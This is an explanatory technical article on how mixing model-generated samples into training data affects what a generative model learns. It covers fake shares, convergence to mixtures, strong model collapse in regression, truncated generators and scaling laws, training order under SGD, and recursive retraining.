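# Training a generative model on real and generated samples: how the fake share changes what is learned

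## The target, the generator and the fake share

A generative model is a computer program that learns a probability distribution from examples and then produces new examples. Language models do this with text. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, do it mostly with images. The developer has a finite collection of samples from an unknown distribution and adjusts a neural network until the distribution the network encodes comes close to the unknown one (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

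Real samples come from that unknown distribution, which is called the target distribution and written p*. A generator, written g, is any model whose samples enter the training set, such as another company's model or an earlier version of the model being trained. Its samples are called fakes, however good they look. Some fakes get into training sets by accident, because developers collect data from a web that now contains a lot of machine output. Developers also add fakes on purpose, because real data can be scarce or expensive.

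Research on the problem picked up in 2023, when several groups repeatedly trained models on the output of their predecessors. Sina Alemohammad and co-authors did this with image generators. The best-known paper, by Ilia Shumailov and co-authors, appeared in *Nature* in July 2024. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the early work assumed that all existing data disappear after each round, so that the next model trains only on the newest fakes. Critics replied in 2024 that existing data aren't deleted when a model finishes training. Much of the argument since then has been about how many fakes there are, which model they came from, and what happens to the old data.

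### What maximum likelihood aims at

The standard training rule is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter setting θ that makes the training samples most probable. In practice, this means maximising the average of log p_θ(x) over those samples, where p_θ is the model's distribution at setting θ. The set of these distributions for all θ is the model family.

To see where this leads, let q be the distribution that the training samples actually come from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model to q is

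KL(q ‖ p_θ) = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log p_θ(x)],

where E_q means the average over q. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The first term does not contain θ, so training cannot change it. The second average is what the mean log-likelihood of a large training set approximates. Making the likelihood as large as possible therefore makes the divergence as small as possible, and with unlimited data the rule selects the member of the family closest to q in this sense.

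The closest model in the family can still be far from q. Suppose q has two equal humps, centred at −2 and 2, each with variance 1, and the family contains only single bell curves. The closest bell curve has mean 0 and variance 5 (1 from within the humps, 4 from the distance between them), and its peak is in the gap between the humps, where q has few samples. A wide curve like this minimises the divergence because the divergence grows very large when a model gives too little probability to a region where q has some, and is infinite when the model gives that region none.

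The maximum likelihood objective depends on q, the distribution of all the training samples, and not on p*, the distribution of real samples. If every training sample is real, q and p* are the same. If some are generated, maximum likelihood still moves the model toward q, and nothing in the objective corrects for the generated samples.

Two other distance measures are common in this literature. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves on a line, its square is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 is therefore at squared distance 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 from the standard bell curve, which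 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### Bias, variance and consistency

A training set is finite, so the fitted model also has sampling error. Estimating a mean is the simplest case. Suppose the heights of adults in a city have true mean μ = 170 cm and variance σ² = 100 cm² (a standard deviation of 10 cm). A surveyor measures n adults chosen at random and reports their average height.

The bias of this estimate is its expected value minus the truth, which here is zero. Its variance measures how much the estimate would vary if the surveyor repeated the survey many times. The variance equals σ²/n, which is 1 for a hundred people and 0.01 for ten thousand. The mean squared error is the expected squared distance from the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance.

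If the surveyor's tape reads half a centimetre too high, the mean squared error with a hundred people is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the tape accounts for only a fifth of it. With ten thousand people the error is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, nearly all of it from the tape. Measuring more people with the same tape cannot bring the error below 0.25.

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the truth as the data increase. The average taken with the good tape is consistent, unlike the one taken with the bad tape. Bias is a different fault from inconsistency. The textbook estimate of a variance that divides by n is biased at every sample size but still consistent. Its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, so on average it is 10% low for ten people and 0.1% low for a thousand. If a surveyor measures ten thousand people but reports only the height of the first, that estimate of the average height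 is unbiased but inconsistent, because its variance stays at 100 however many people are measured.

### Counting the fakes

The fake share, φ, is the fraction of training samples that a generator produced. The fake-to-real ratio, λ, is the number of fakes per real sample. Each determines the other:

φ = λ/(1 + λ) and λ = φ/(1 − φ).

A developer who adds 15,000 generated images to 60,000 photographs has λ = 0.25 and φ = 0.2. Adding 180,000 instead gives λ = 3 and φ = 0.75. At high ratios, φ changes little even when the real share falls by a large proportion. Going from λ = 9 to λ = 18 raises φ only from 0.90 to about 0.95 but nearly halves the real share. If the developer pools the real and generated images without labels, the training distribution is the mixture q = (1 − φ)p* + φg.

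Published symbols clash badly here, and α is the worst offender.

- Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, use α for the expected share of fakes in each new batch.
- Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, use it for the share of fresh real data.
- In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) it sets the number of synthetic images relative to the real ones, which is λ.
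- In *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) it is the probability that the previous model supplied a sample's label, while the input being labelled is always real.

An α of 0.2 means a fake share φ of 0.2 for Turgeman and Tirer, 0.8 for Khelifa and colleagues, and 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*. The meaning of ρ also varies. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, it is the fraction of the real training set kept in the experiments. For Turgeman and Tirer, it is the size of the data pool in one round divided by its size in the next.

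The fake share is also easy to misread because it can refer to the newest batch or to all the data collected so far. If a developer starts with 1,000 real samples and adds batches of 1,000 that are each 80% fake, the pool is 40% fake after one batch and 72% fake after nine.

Estimates for the web show the same split. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, examined a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. The study found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was 35%. The first figure describes the whole stock of pages, and the second is closer to the share in new batches. As ratios of flagged to unflagged pages,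 they are λ ≈ 0.11 and λ ≈ 0.54.

According to the Pew Research Center's methodology page, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the 35% figure describes a minority of pages that may not be typical. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were presumably false alarms.

A later and much larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (λ ≈ 0.32), and that the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. This estimate is likely higher than the earlier one because the study corrected for AI text that detectors miss and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The study's coverage of all languages cannot explain the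 gap, because English pages had the higher share.

Neither estimate is the φ of any actual training set. Developers filter what they collect, and a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished is not a fake in the same sense as one written entirely by a chatbot. The share also depends on where developers collect. Visokay and colleagues estimated it at 11.6% on the web's most central domains and 27.5% on the least connected ones.

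### One round and many rounds

The one-round limit is what the model approaches as the training set of a single round grows without bound, with φ and g fixed. Sampling error vanishes in this limit, leaving only the effects of the mixture itself and of a model family that may not contain the mixture.

In the long-run limit, the developer trains a model, draws fakes from it, trains the next model on a set that includes them, and repeats this indefinitely, perhaps with only a thousand samples in each round. Every round replaces the generator, and small errors can keep adding up or cancelling. For diffusion models, Khelifa and colleagues ask whether the sequence of learned distributions converges to a specific distribution, what that distribution is, and how fast the sequence approaches it.

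A distribution is a fixed point if another round of retraining leaves it unchanged. If repeated retraining has a long-run limit, that limit is normally a fixed point. But a fixed point may not be a long-run limit, because retraining that starts near it can move away, as a pencil balanced on its tip falls when nudged.

"Consistency" needs a qualifier here because the data can grow through larger rounds or more rounds, and an estimate may converge to the truth in one case but not the other.

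### Four ways of handling the data

Most recursive set-ups in the literature are versions of four schemes. In the table, round 1 trains on n real samples, and each later round draws n fakes from the latest model. The sizes are equal only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Scheme | Training set in round t, from t = 2 on | Fake share φ | Where information about the target enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with fakes only | n fakes from the latest model | 1 | In round 1 only; afterwards it survives only in what the latest model has retained |
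| Fixed real set plus new fakes | The n real samples of round 1 and n fakes from the latest model | 1/2 | In round 1; the same real samples return every time |
| Accumulation | The n real samples of round 1 and all fakes so far | (t − 1)/t | In round 1; the real samples stay in the pool, but their share shrinks |
| Fresh real data | n new real samples and n fakes from the latest model | 1/2 | In every round |

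He, Xu and Cheng (2025) compare the same four schemes in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* and separate the last from the rest. In the first three, every fake descends from one batch of real data, so all the fakes together cannot hold more information about the target than that batch did. They liken this to bootstrapping, or resampling one's own data, which helps to gauge uncertainty but adds no knowledge of the population. The argument gives only an upper limit, and the first three schemes may well differ in how much of the original information they preserve.

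The ceiling also depends on a closed loop, where no information enters from outside. Fakes from an outside generator carry information from that generator's training data, and people who discard bad fakes before training add their knowledge of what real samples look like.

In practice, data collections mix these schemes. Turgeman and Tirer combine the last two. Each round adds a batch of fresh real samples and fakes, the developer keeps everything, and nobody can tell which samples are real. By contrast, He and colleagues discard the old data but assume that samples are labeled as real or fake, so the developer can weight them differently. They justify discarding old data partly by privacy law, since a company may not be free to keep its users' data indefinitely. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a variant in which data accumulate but each model trains on only a subsample. According to *Can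 Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), theorists have paid comparatively little attention to the case where new real and new synthetic data arrive together, although it most resembles the web.

### What counts as collapse

The usual name for the feared outcome is model collapse, meaning roughly a lasting deterioration caused by training on generated data. Beyond that, agreement ends. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers by hand and counted eight definitions, some of which conflict. Several of them rest on the population risk, which is the model's expected loss on real data. The definitions that matter most, including one from outside that count, are these:

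- Unbounded error: the population risk grows without limit as the rounds go on.
- Error above the first model's: the population risk ends up higher than training on real data alone would have left it, by any amount.
- Inconsistency: in the version of He and colleagues, the long-run mean squared error of the parameters stays above some positive constant, however large the samples in each round.
- Loss of tails: the model stops producing rare kinds of data.
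- A changed scaling law: the curve that relates error to the amount of training data takes a different shape once fakes are in the mix. Suppose that a hundred times more data used to cut the error tenfold and now cuts it only threefold.

The rest of the eight are a "catastrophic" rise in risk (usually with no stated threshold), variance shrinking to zero, whole categories merging or disappearing, and the model generating samples that the real distribution would never produce.

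These definitions can disagree about the same process. Suppose the first model has a mean squared error of 0.010, and the error rises over later rounds to 0.020 and stays there. Suppose also that using ten times as many samples in every round would divide both errors by ten. The process has not collapsed under the first definition, because the error is bounded, but it has under the second, because the error is twice that of the first model. By the standard of He and colleagues, it has not collapsed, because large enough samples make the long-run error arbitrarily small. Turgeman and Tirer also treat avoiding collapse as consistency, but they hold the sample sizes to a given schedule and require the error to go to zero as the rounds continue. The process fails their test because its error levels off above zero.

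This has happened with real data. In their position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues point to a figure from Alemohammad and co-authors in which an image generator's error doubles by the fifth round and then levels off. Alemohammad and co-authors took this as collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors, who used "collapse" only for error that grows forever, took the same curve as evidence that accumulating data prevents it. Rylan Schaeffer was one of Gerstgrasser's co-authors, so the position paper is not neutral, but its explanation of the disagreement is convincing.

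Another difficulty is that most definitions concern the expected error over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole process, while a developer runs it once. If each round multiplies the spread of the model's outputs by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability, the expected spread never changes. But a typical run of twenty rounds has ten of each, which leaves less than 6% of the original spread. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse through the probability that the final parameters lie more than some fixed distance from the truth, as first the number of rounds and then the sample size go to infinity. *Context Collapse* (2026) also favors statements about almost every run over statements about the mean.

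Losing the tails is the hardest of these to detect from a single error figure. If a dialect makes up 0.1% of all text and a model's loss on it rises by 5 units, the population risk rises by only 0.005, which an ordinary test could easily miss. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish the tail risk, the expected loss on rare data alone, which can get much worse while the population risk still looks good.

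## Fakes from an outside generator: convergence to a mixture

In the simplest case, a model is trained for a single round on a pool of real samples and fakes from a fixed outside generator, with no labels marking which are which. The training distribution is then the mixture q = (1 − φ)p* + φg. If the model family contains q, the model converges to q as more data is collected at the same fake share φ. This mixture differs from the target p* unless the generator is perfect.

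### How far the mixture is from the target

For any event A,

q(A) − p*(A) = φ(g(A) − p*(A)),

so the model inherits a fraction φ of each of the generator's errors. The event on which the generator errs most gives the total variation distance:

TV(p*, q) = φ·TV(p*, g).

Suppose 30% of real pet photographs and 50% of generated ones show cats. With a fake share of φ = 0.2, the share of cats in the model's output converges to 34%. Suppose also that one real photograph in a thousand shows a ferret and that the generator never draws ferrets. The model's output then converges to 0.8 ferrets per thousand images. However bad the generator is, a single round of training reduces the frequency of a rare kind of data by at most the fake share, which is 20% here.

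Nobody can compute TV(p*, g) directly for images, but any detector gives a lower bound. If a detector flags 98% of fakes and 4% of real images, the probability of being flagged differs by 0.94 between the two distributions, so their distance is at least 0.94. In the experiments of *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), classifiers separated real from generated images almost perfectly for all four generators tested. For such generators, TV(p*, g) is close to 1, so the mixture's distance from the target is close to φ.

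This is less serious than it sounds, because total variation counts any reliable difference, including a faint texture that no viewer would notice. The same paper proves that learning rates carry over from synthetic to real data in one favorable regime, but its detector results suggest that the four generators fall outside it. Even so, the error on real test images tended to rise and fall with the error on synthetic ones. The paper does not explain why the typical case is so much better than the worst case.

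The log-likelihood loss gives a milder picture too. The mixture assigns every outcome at least (1 − φ) times its real probability, so

KL(p* ‖ q) ≤ −log(1 − φ).

At φ = 0.2, the extra loss on real data is at most 0.22 nats (units of natural logarithm) per sample for any generator. If a sample is a document of 500 tokens (word pieces), that is less than 0.0005 nats per token. The bound is so low because the opening of a document usually reveals its source, and an ideal model predicts the rest accordingly. Despite its low loss on real text, the model can produce a lot of bad output, because it writes one in five new documents in the generator's style.

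All this assumes a flexible model family. A restricted family converges to its closest member to the mixture, which can approximate the target better or worse than the mixture does. Suppose the target is the standard bell curve, the generator is a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1, and φ is 0.2. A flexible model learns both humps, and four-fifths of its samples follow the target distribution. The closest single bell curve has mean 0.6 and variance 2.44 (1 from within the humps and 0.2 × 0.8 × 9 = 1.44 from the distance between them), so the whole curve is shifted and too wide.

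If the generator instead draws uniformly between −1.73 and 1.73, its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, like the target's, but it has no tails. The closest bell curve to every mixture is then the target itself, even at φ = 0.9. A flexible model would learn the mixture's thinned tails, but the bell curve family cannot represent them.

### Estimating a mean from real and fake samples

With finite data, fakes also reduce noise. Suppose a developer estimates the mean of a distribution with variance σ² by averaging n real samples and m fakes. The fakes have the same variance, but the generator's mean is off by δ. The expected average misses the truth by φδ, with φ = m/(n + m), and its variance is σ²/(n + m). The mean squared error is therefore

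φ²δ² + σ²/(n + m).

With 100 real samples and σ = 1:

| Fakes | φ | δ | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0075 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.0010 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0150 |

Adding a hundred fakes from the better generator cuts the error by a quarter, but adding eight hundred more reverses most of that reduction. Adding a hundred fakes from a generator twice as far from the real distribution raises the error by half.

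Since n + m = n/(1 − φ), the error also equals φ²δ² + (1 − φ)σ²/n. It is below the real-only error σ²/n exactly when

φδ² < σ²/n.

The best share is half the break-even share, φ = σ²/(2nδ²), if this is less than 1. For δ = 0.1 the best share is 0.5, or 100 fakes. For δ = 0.2 it is 0.125, or about 14 fakes, and the error is 0.0094. If the generator's squared error δ² is no larger than the error of the developer's own estimate, any number of fakes helps.

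The break-even condition also explains why the same share of fakes can help when there is little data and hurt when there is a lot. More data reduce the noise but not the bias φδ. Take φ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. With 20 real samples, adding 20 fakes lowers the error from 0.0500 to 0.0275. With 200 of each, the fakes don't change the error. With 10,000 of each, the error is 0.00255, about 25 times the 0.0001 from the real samples alone.

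For the error to keep falling in proportion to 1/n, the fake share has to fall at least as fast as 1/√n. With a hundred times more data, for example, the share has to be at least ten times smaller. If a developer adds a fixed number of fakes and then keeps collecting real samples, the share falls faster than required, roughly as 1/n, and the bias shrinks faster than the noise.

### Fakes from a generator fitted to the same real samples

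In the formula above, the generator's error is independent of the errors in the developer's real samples, which is true if the generator learned from other data. Suppose it learned from 100 separate real samples, again with σ = 1. Its mean then has an average squared error of 0.01, and the expected error of the developer's pooled estimate with 100 fakes is again 0.0075.

Suppose instead that the developer fits the generator to the same 100 real samples. The generator's mean is now their average, and the fakes scatter around it. Pooling gives back the real average plus some extra noise, with mean squared error

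σ²/n + φ²σ²/m.

The error is 0.0125 with 100 fakes and 0.0109 with 900, and it never goes below the 0.0100 from the real samples alone. One set of fakes cuts the error by a quarter and the other raises it by a quarter, although nobody could tell the two sets apart by looking at them.

This is the same limit on closed loops, and it applies to much more than averages. The fakes are generated from only the real samples and some random numbers, so any estimate computed from the real samples and the fakes is a randomized estimate computed from the real samples alone. Averaging it over the random numbers gives an estimate whose expected squared error is no higher.

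The argument limits the best possible procedure, but actual training may fall short of that. A neural network can extract less than its training set contains, and extra fakes may then help by smoothing what it learns. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* tests this with four image classifier architectures, six datasets and four kinds of generator, with each generator fitted only to the classifier's training images. Adding fakes raised test accuracy in some combinations and lowered it in others. On five of the six datasets, generators tended to help less when their fakes were easier to distinguish from real data.

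The paper also proves that the gain can't exceed the excess risk of the classifier trained on real images alone, which is how far that classifier's risk is above the lowest its architecture allows. On the two CIFAR datasets of small photographs, the most accurate architecture gained least. Cropping, flipping and otherwise transforming real images gave most of the largest gains without any generator, with the same number of training steps. The number of steps matters because the experiments fixed the number of passes through the data, so a classifier with more fakes also trained for longer. The results fit the view that these fakes mostly help a classifier use its real images better.

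### Fakes that leave things out

Developers of large models use scaling laws to plan. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave the first theory of how generated data change these laws. Their simplest model is a memorizer. The item with frequency rank i occurs with probability proportional to i^(−β), where β > 1, and each item has one correct answer. The model answers correctly for items it has seen and fails on all others. With T real samples, its error falls as T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β. For β = 3/2, a thousand times more data reduces the error by a factor of ten.

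Now suppose a generator never produces items beyond rank k. A memorizer that trains only on its output has an error of order

T^(−c) + k^(−(β−1)).

The second term is roughly the probability that a real sample is one of the missing items. With β = 3/2 and k = 1,000, it is about 0.03, and the error levels off after about 32,000 samples (k^β). Such cutoffs can be deliberate, as when developers have their models sample only from the more likely words, which many do. They also arise without anyone choosing them, because the training data of a generator trained on T₀ real samples lacks most of the rarest items. The error is then of order T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), so fakes beyond T₀ reduce it little.

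If a share 1 − φ of the samples is real, the error plateaus only until T reaches about k^β/(1 − φ). It then falls again as ((1 − φ)T)^(−c), the rate for the real samples alone. With 2% real data, the plateau in the example ends at around 1.6 million samples. Before the plateau, fakes are as good as real data, which may explain some reports of models that improved when developers added fakes. The error can fall again because these fakes are incomplete but never wrong, so when a real sample supplies the missing answer for a rare item, no fake contradicts it.

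Dohmatob and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on Wikipedia text. The model received the first 96 tokens of each passage and generated the last 32, which became training data for the next model. The scaling curve flattened from one generation of fakes to the next. Mixing in 2% of the original text reduced the damage considerably, and the curve bent roughly as predicted.

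They also pointed out that full recovery can't be expected for ordinary text, because a passage has many acceptable continuations and the model has to learn a distribution instead of a single answer. The distance between the real distribution and the mixture, which is φ·TV(p*, g) in total variation, then sets a lower limit on the error.

### Fakes that contradict the real data

The best-known result on mixtures concerns fake samples whose labels follow the wrong rule. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from a list x of d input values. Real labels follow y = x·w₁ + noise, and fake labels follow y = x·w₂ + noise, where w₂ = w₁ + δ for a random vector δ. Real and fake inputs have the same distribution. The developer fits one linear rule to all n samples, a share φ of them fake, and tests it on real data.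 The mismatch c² is the average squared difference between the two rules' noise-free labels for the same input.

The theorem describes the limit in which d and n grow together at a fixed ratio. The test error splits into

B + V + ζ.

B is the squared bias, which comes from any penalty on large coefficients or from having fewer samples than inputs. V is the variance caused by label noise. These two are the classical terms, and they would be the whole error if both kinds of label followed the same rule. The mismatch adds ζ. In the simplest case, with independent inputs of variance 1, label noise of variance σ², more samples than inputs and no penalty, B is zero and the other terms are

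V = σ²·d/(n − d),

ζ = φ²c² + φ(1 − φ)c²·d/(n − d).

As n grows with d and φ fixed, V vanishes, and so does the second part of ζ, which arises because chance spreads the fakes unevenly over the directions of the input space. The first part remains, for the same reason as with the mean. With unlimited data, least squares converges to the weighted average (1 − φ)w₁ + φw₂, which differs from w₁ by φδ, giving a squared error of φ²c².

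With 100 inputs, σ = 1, c² = 1 and φ = 0.1, the error of the mixed fit is 0.021 at 10,000 samples, compared with 0.011 if the developer discards the fakes. At a million samples, the errors are 0.0101 and 0.00011. A hundred times more data only about halves the error of the mixed fit, while the error from the real samples alone is now about ninety times smaller than that of the mixed fit.

Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and write that as little as one fake per thousand samples can cause it. That is correct if collapse means a changed scaling law, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect is. At φ = 0.001 the floor is a millionth of c². In the example just given, sampling error falls to that level only at around 100 million samples, or a million per input. A developer with less data would hardly notice the fakes. At φ = 0.5 the floor is a quarter of c², which sampling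 error reaches at about 500 samples in the same example.

### Larger models

A linear rule has no size to vary, so Dohmatob and colleagues also analyzed a simple stand-in for a neural network, in which the first layer is random and frozen and only the last layer is trained. Its width represents model size. The error has the same three terms, and without a penalty all three rise sharply where the width equals the number of samples, which is where the network is just large enough to fit every training sample exactly. Below that width, inaccurate fakes generally do more harm to larger networks, but above it this tendency can reverse.

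In a simulation with 600 inputs and 500 samples, 50 of them fake, the widest networks did best when the fakes were accurate, and medium-width networks did best when the fakes were inaccurate. Very narrow networks never did best, because they can't represent the real rule either.

Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, obtained a simpler expression for a related model with D trainable parameters. Up to constants, the floor is

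φ²(1 − D^(1−b)),

where b > 1 describes how quickly the mismatch fades across the less important directions of the data. Larger models have a higher floor because they can represent more of the fakes' rule, just as a flexible family learned the thinned tails that a bell curve could not. The effect is limited, however. With b = 1.5, going from 100 parameters to 10,000 takes the factor in brackets from 0.90 to 0.99. Over the same range, the error from being too small to represent the real rule keeps shrinking. The formula is a reason to expect less from a larger model on mixed data, and only sometimes a reason to prefer a smaller one.

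### The GPT-2 experiment

To test this on language, Dohmatob and colleagues used BabiStories, a collection of 2.2 million stories in the vocabulary of a small child. They trained GPT-2-small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on these stories and used it to generate new continuations of the stories' openings. Then they trained new models on mixtures of real and generated text, for up to about 4 billion tokens. They tried eleven fake shares between 0% and 100%, with 0.1% the smallest above zero. Even moderate shares slowed the fall in test loss.

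This supports the theorem less than it may seem to. The blended curves slowed down but did not reach a floor; the researchers expected them to plateau, or at least become much flatter, with more data. They also plotted the loss against total tokens. At φ = 0.5, only 1 billion of a model's first 2 billion training tokens come from the original stories, so some of the delay may come from having less original data. The generator was also trained on the same stories that its output then diluted, so its fakes could add no information, and an outside generator might have done better.

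The "real" stories were also machine-made, written by the larger language model Mixtral-8x7B. This doesn't undermine the experiment, because the target is whatever distribution the developer wants to learn. The floor did appear in a smaller test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where another network supplied the fake labels and the error leveled off as the fake share rose.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Dohmatob and colleagues compared networks of 124, 166 and 204 million parameters trained only on fake stories. The larger networks had lower loss below 10 billion tokens, and the smaller ones had lower loss above 30 billion. Li and Zou trained models of 16, 30 and 51 million parameters on Wikipedia text with φ = 0.9 and compared each with a model of the same size trained only on real text. At small and intermediate amounts of data, the gap was wider for the larger models.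 The two findings do not directly contradict each other, since fakes can harm a larger model more and still leave it better than a smaller one, but neither clearly confirms the theory.

### What the floor depends on

The regression theorem holds the generator's quality fixed while the developer's data grow without limit. In practice, generators also improve. If someone fits the fake rule to a separate set of n_g real samples, its mismatch c² is about σ²d/n_g, and the floor becomes φ²σ²d/n_g. When n_g grows in proportion to n, the floor falls as fast as the sampling error, so the scaling law still holds. At φ = 0.5 and n_g = n, the floor adds only a quarter to the sampling error. The floor is a serious problem when the developer's own data would support a much better model than the generator, but much less serious when the generator was trained on more data than the developer will ever have.

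Dohmatob and colleagues considered another way to improve the fakes, relabeling them with each newly trained model. In theory this removes the floor as long as real data remain a fixed share. But in their simulations with φ = 0.5, it did worse than training on the real half alone.

The fixed share of fakes is also an assumption. A developer who controls the number of fakes can let their share shrink as real data arrive, and the floor then shrinks with the square of that share. Developers who rely on web crawls have less control over the share, which has been rising in those crawls.

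The theorem's least realistic assumption for language models is that nothing in a sample hints at its origin. Real and fake inputs look alike in the theorem, and one linear rule has to serve for both, so the best rule is a compromise between the two. A long document contains many hints, and a flexible model can follow one rule after a human-sounding opening and another after a machine-sounding one. That is why the loss bound of −log(1 − φ) per document can be so small. The regression floor is therefore a better guide to tasks such as labeling images, where a model gives one short answer to an input that looks the same whether the sample is real or fake, than to the loss on long text.

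### Fakes first, real data last

The developer may also know which samples are real. That makes it possible to weight them differently, or to use them at different times, and Li and Zou worked out what timing alone can do. They keep the two linear rules but replace the exact least-squares fit with stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks. It takes one sample at a time and moves the parameters w a small step toward a better prediction:

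w ← w − γ(x·w − y)x,

where γ is the step size. Each sample is used once.

If real and fake samples arrive in random order, real ones pull w toward w₁ and fake ones pull it toward w₂. The pulls balance at w₁ + φδ, and the excess risk approaches a floor of order φ²c², as in the least-squares case. Li and Zou prove matching upper and lower bounds for this limit, so the floor does not depend on exact fitting. Averaging the parameters over the whole run does not remove it either.

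Training on all the fakes first and all the real samples last removes the floor, even at the same φ. The fakes then determine only where the second stage starts, and every real sample reduces the error left from that start. By the same reasoning, training in the reverse order leads to the fake rule and a floor of order c², which is worse than mixing.

The absence of a floor is not much of a recommendation by itself, because training on the real samples alone has none either. What matters is whether the fakes provide a better start than no training at all, and for this Li and Zou have an exact condition. Compare two runs that end with the same N real samples, in the same order and with the same step sizes. One begins at w₀, and the other at w_M, the result of M steps on fakes. Let ‖u‖²_K be the expected squared error on real data that remains from an initial error u after the N real steps.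 The run with fakes has the lower expected risk if and only if

E‖w_M − w₁‖²_K < ‖w₀ − w₁‖²_K.

This measure gives much more weight to errors that the real samples would leave in place than to errors they would soon correct.

In one dimension the condition is easy to check. Let the real rule be y = θx + noise, with x equal to 1 or −1, and let the fake rule have slope θ + δ and noise variance σ₂². With steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the first stage, fakes help exactly when

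δ² + σ₂²/M < (w₀ − θ)².

When θ = 1, w₀ = 0 and σ₂ = 1, it takes two fakes to improve on the starting point if δ = 0.5, and six if δ = 0.9. If δ = 1.1, no number of fakes is enough, because even a perfect copy of the fake rule is further from the truth than the starting point.

The condition determines whether fakes help, but the benefit may be tiny. Suppose the second stage uses 99 real samples with noise variance 1 and steps of size 1/2, 1/3, down to 1/100. The starting value then has weight 1/100 in the final estimate, the same as each real sample. A hundred fakes with δ = 0.5 reduce the squared starting error from 1 to 0.26, but they reduce the final risk by less than 1%. Larger gains require many dimensions, including some that the real samples barely cover. In the general theorem, too, fakes don't reduce the variance that comes from noise in the real labels. Averaging in the earlier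 example did reduce noise, but it added the bias φδ.

Li and Zou tried both schedules on real data. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, a weak network trained on 5,000 of the images supplied the fake labels. With random mixing, the test loss soon leveled off, at a higher level for larger φ. With fakes first, the loss kept falling but ended only slightly lower than with random mixing. For Wikipedia text, the fakes came from DistilGPT-2, a small language model trained on other text. At fake shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, random mixing kept the loss above that of training on real text alone, while fakes-first training came closer to it.

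Their last experiment bears most directly on the exact condition. They trained a small language model on 25 to 200 million tokens of fake text and then on up to 50 million tokens of real text, and compared it with a model trained only on the real text. Fakes that DistilGPT-2 wrote at moderate randomness lowered the final loss, and more of them lowered it further. Fakes written at higher randomness helped less, and only in larger amounts. Fakes written at extreme randomness made the model worse than the one trained only on real text. Since DistilGPT-2 had learned from data outside the experiment, the gains don't conflict with the rule that a generator fitted to the developer's own samples adds no information.

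## Fakes from the model itself: why the target remains a fixed point

When an outside generator supplies the fakes, its error never changes, so part of that error stays in the model however long training goes on. When the fakes come from the previous version of the model itself, any improvement in the model also improves the fakes for the next round. With unlimited samples and a perfect learner (one that reproduces its training distribution exactly), the model therefore converges to the target at every fake share below 1.

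### The recursion with unlimited samples

Let p(t) be the model's distribution after t rounds of retraining. The starting model p(0) can be wrong for any reason, perhaps because the developer trained it on a small or outdated dataset. In each later round, a share 1 − φ of the training samples is real and a share φ comes from the latest model. A perfect learner reproduces this mixture:

p(t+1) = (1 − φ)p* + φp(t).

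Subtracting p* from both sides gives

p(t+1) − p* = φ(p(t) − p*),

and therefore, after t rounds,

p(t) − p* = φ^t (p(0) − p*).

Every round multiplies every error by φ, so φ affects only the speed of the return.

| φ | Initial error left after 10 rounds | Rounds until at most 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00001% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 459 |
| 1 | 100% | never |

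At φ = 1 the recursion reduces to p(t+1) = p(t), so every distribution is a fixed point and the model keeps its initial errors. With finite samples, it also drifts. The fake share matters in a similar way when people select which fakes enter the training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) shows that the outcome depends on the starting point if all the data are generated, but that mixing in enough of a fixed reference distribution leads to the same equilibrium from any start.

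The fake share may also vary between rounds. The fraction of the initial error left is then the product of the fake shares so far. If the real share in round t is 1/(t + 1), this product after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), so the error still tends to zero even though the real share does too. If the real share is 1/(t + 1)², the error only falls towards half its initial value. In general, the error tends to zero if the real shares add up to infinity over all rounds.

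Whether the real data are fresh or the same in every round matters only when samples are finite, because an unlimited set already determines p*. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) starts from the same kind of mixture and distinguishes it from a scheme that keeps adding back real samples from the first round.

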